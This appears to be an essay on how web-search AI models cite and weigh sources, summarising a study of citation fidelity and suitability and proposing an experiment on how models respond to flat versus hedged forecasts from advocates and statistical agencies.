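In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search and evaluated 761,495 citations. They marked fidelity, suitability and purpose separately. Fidelity is whether the sentence reflects what the cited page says. Suitability is whether that type of source is credible for the subject. A personal blog may be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. The mark for purpose depends on whether the page's purpose fits the question, so a promotional page loses marks when cited for a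 factual question.

About 31 per cent of citations failed on fidelity, 27 per cent on suitability and 5 per cent on purpose. Models that did well on one of the first two often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8 per cent of the time but misrepresented its sources 42 per cent of the time, while a Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources 30 per cent of the time and misrepresented them 12 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, between 71 and 96 per cent of responses contained at least one failed citation. Most of the variation was between companies rather than between models from the same company, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the companies' search systems.

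These rates are approximate. Another model, GPT-4o mini, did the marking, though it agreed well with human markers on samples of 200. The researchers could retrieve only 58 per cent of the cited pages, and forums were especially likely to block access.

An answer might repeat a campaign group's claim that "household bills will rise by 40 per cent" and link to the group's page. It would get full marks for fidelity and pass a checklist that compares a summary's certainty with its source's. Its mark for suitability would depend on how the marker classified a campaign group. Neither mark would show that the claim is a forecast, or that the group gave no evidence for it.

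### A test for forecasts in advocacy writing

None of these tests varies the source of a forecast and the confidence of its wording together. A fairly simple experiment could vary both. The tester writes one projection in eight versions, combining two sources (an advocate or a statistical agency), two wordings (flat or hedged) and the presence or absence of the condition the projection depends on. At one extreme, a campaign group states that "data centres in the county will use at least 3 terawatt-hours in 2030". At the other, a statistical agency states that "if current planning rules stay in force, data centres in the county are projected to use at least 3 terawatt-hours in 2030".

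For each version, the model estimates the probability of the outcome without seeing the text, estimates it again after reading the text, and writes a summary for an ordinary user, each in a new conversation. The summary has to be separate because a model that has just estimated a probability may write more carefully than usual.

Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent and gives these invented answers after reading:

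| Source and wording | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, flat | 70% | 62% |
| Agency, hedged | 58% | 56% |
| Advocate, flat | 66% | 60% |
| Advocate, hedged | 48% | 46% |

The tester can calculate each effect by averaging over the other differences. The agency's versions average 61.5 per cent and the advocate's 55, a difference of 6.5 points. Flat versions average 64.5 per cent and hedged ones 52, a difference of 12.5 points, so the wording matters almost twice as much as the source. Removing the condition adds 4.5 points. An advocate who writes "will" and drops the condition (66 per cent) persuades this model more than an agency that describes its projection properly (56 per cent).

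A model can reasonably give some weight to a forecast's wording. A statistical agency chooses carefully between "will" and "is projected to", so its wording is evidence of how sure it is. An advocate who writes "will" regardless provides almost no such evidence, although an unusual hedge from an advocate may be a concession and deserve some weight. A good model should therefore respond less to flat wording from the advocate than from the agency, but the model in the table responds more, by 16 points for the advocate and 9 for the agency. The same reasoning applies to a missing condition, since an agency would normally state one and an advocate often wouldn't. Setting exact targets would require counting how often past flat and hedged forecasts from each kind of source came true.

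Markers would record separately whether each summary names the source, makes clear that the claim is a forecast or projection, keeps any condition attached to the claim, and sounds more certain than the evidence justifies. If a model does the marking, people should check a sample.

The experiment needs several controls:

- **Measurements.** The same advocate and agency also report a figure that the model can check against a published table. The model should accept it from both. This would expose a model that distrusts everything advocates write.
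- **The other side.** A trade association makes the opposite forecast with the same wording, as in the earlier check for uneven corrections.
- **No source.** One version names nobody, which shows how much of the shift comes from the text alone.
- **Length.** Hedges and conditions add words, so the shorter versions need a neutral sentence to match.
- **Names.** Invented organisations swap places between projections, so that an appealing name doesn't distort the result. A second run with real organisations would show how much their reputations add.
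- **Retrieval.** Another run places the text on a web page that the model has to find, because software may remove the publisher's name before the model reads it.

The measurements are especially important because, without them, a cautious model could do well by ignoring everything. If a model answered 30 per cent to all eight versions, it would not be unduly swayed by the wording, but it would also have learned nothing from the agency. Putting "may" in every summary would keep a model from ever overstating a forecast, but the model would fail on the measurements by hedging them too.

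With 100 projections, eight versions and five repeats, each model would give 4,000 probabilities after reading and write 4,000 summaries. The number of projections matters more than the number of repeats, because repeats only average out the randomness in a model's answers to the same text. The projections should cover many subjects and places and be obscure enough that the model hasn't memorised the figures.

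If some of the test forecasts concern the next quarter or year, the tester can also calculate Brier scores for the model's probabilities without a long wait. If those probabilities are less accurate after the model reads the sources than before, it is weighting the sources wrongly, even if it seems discerning because it discounts advocates heavily.
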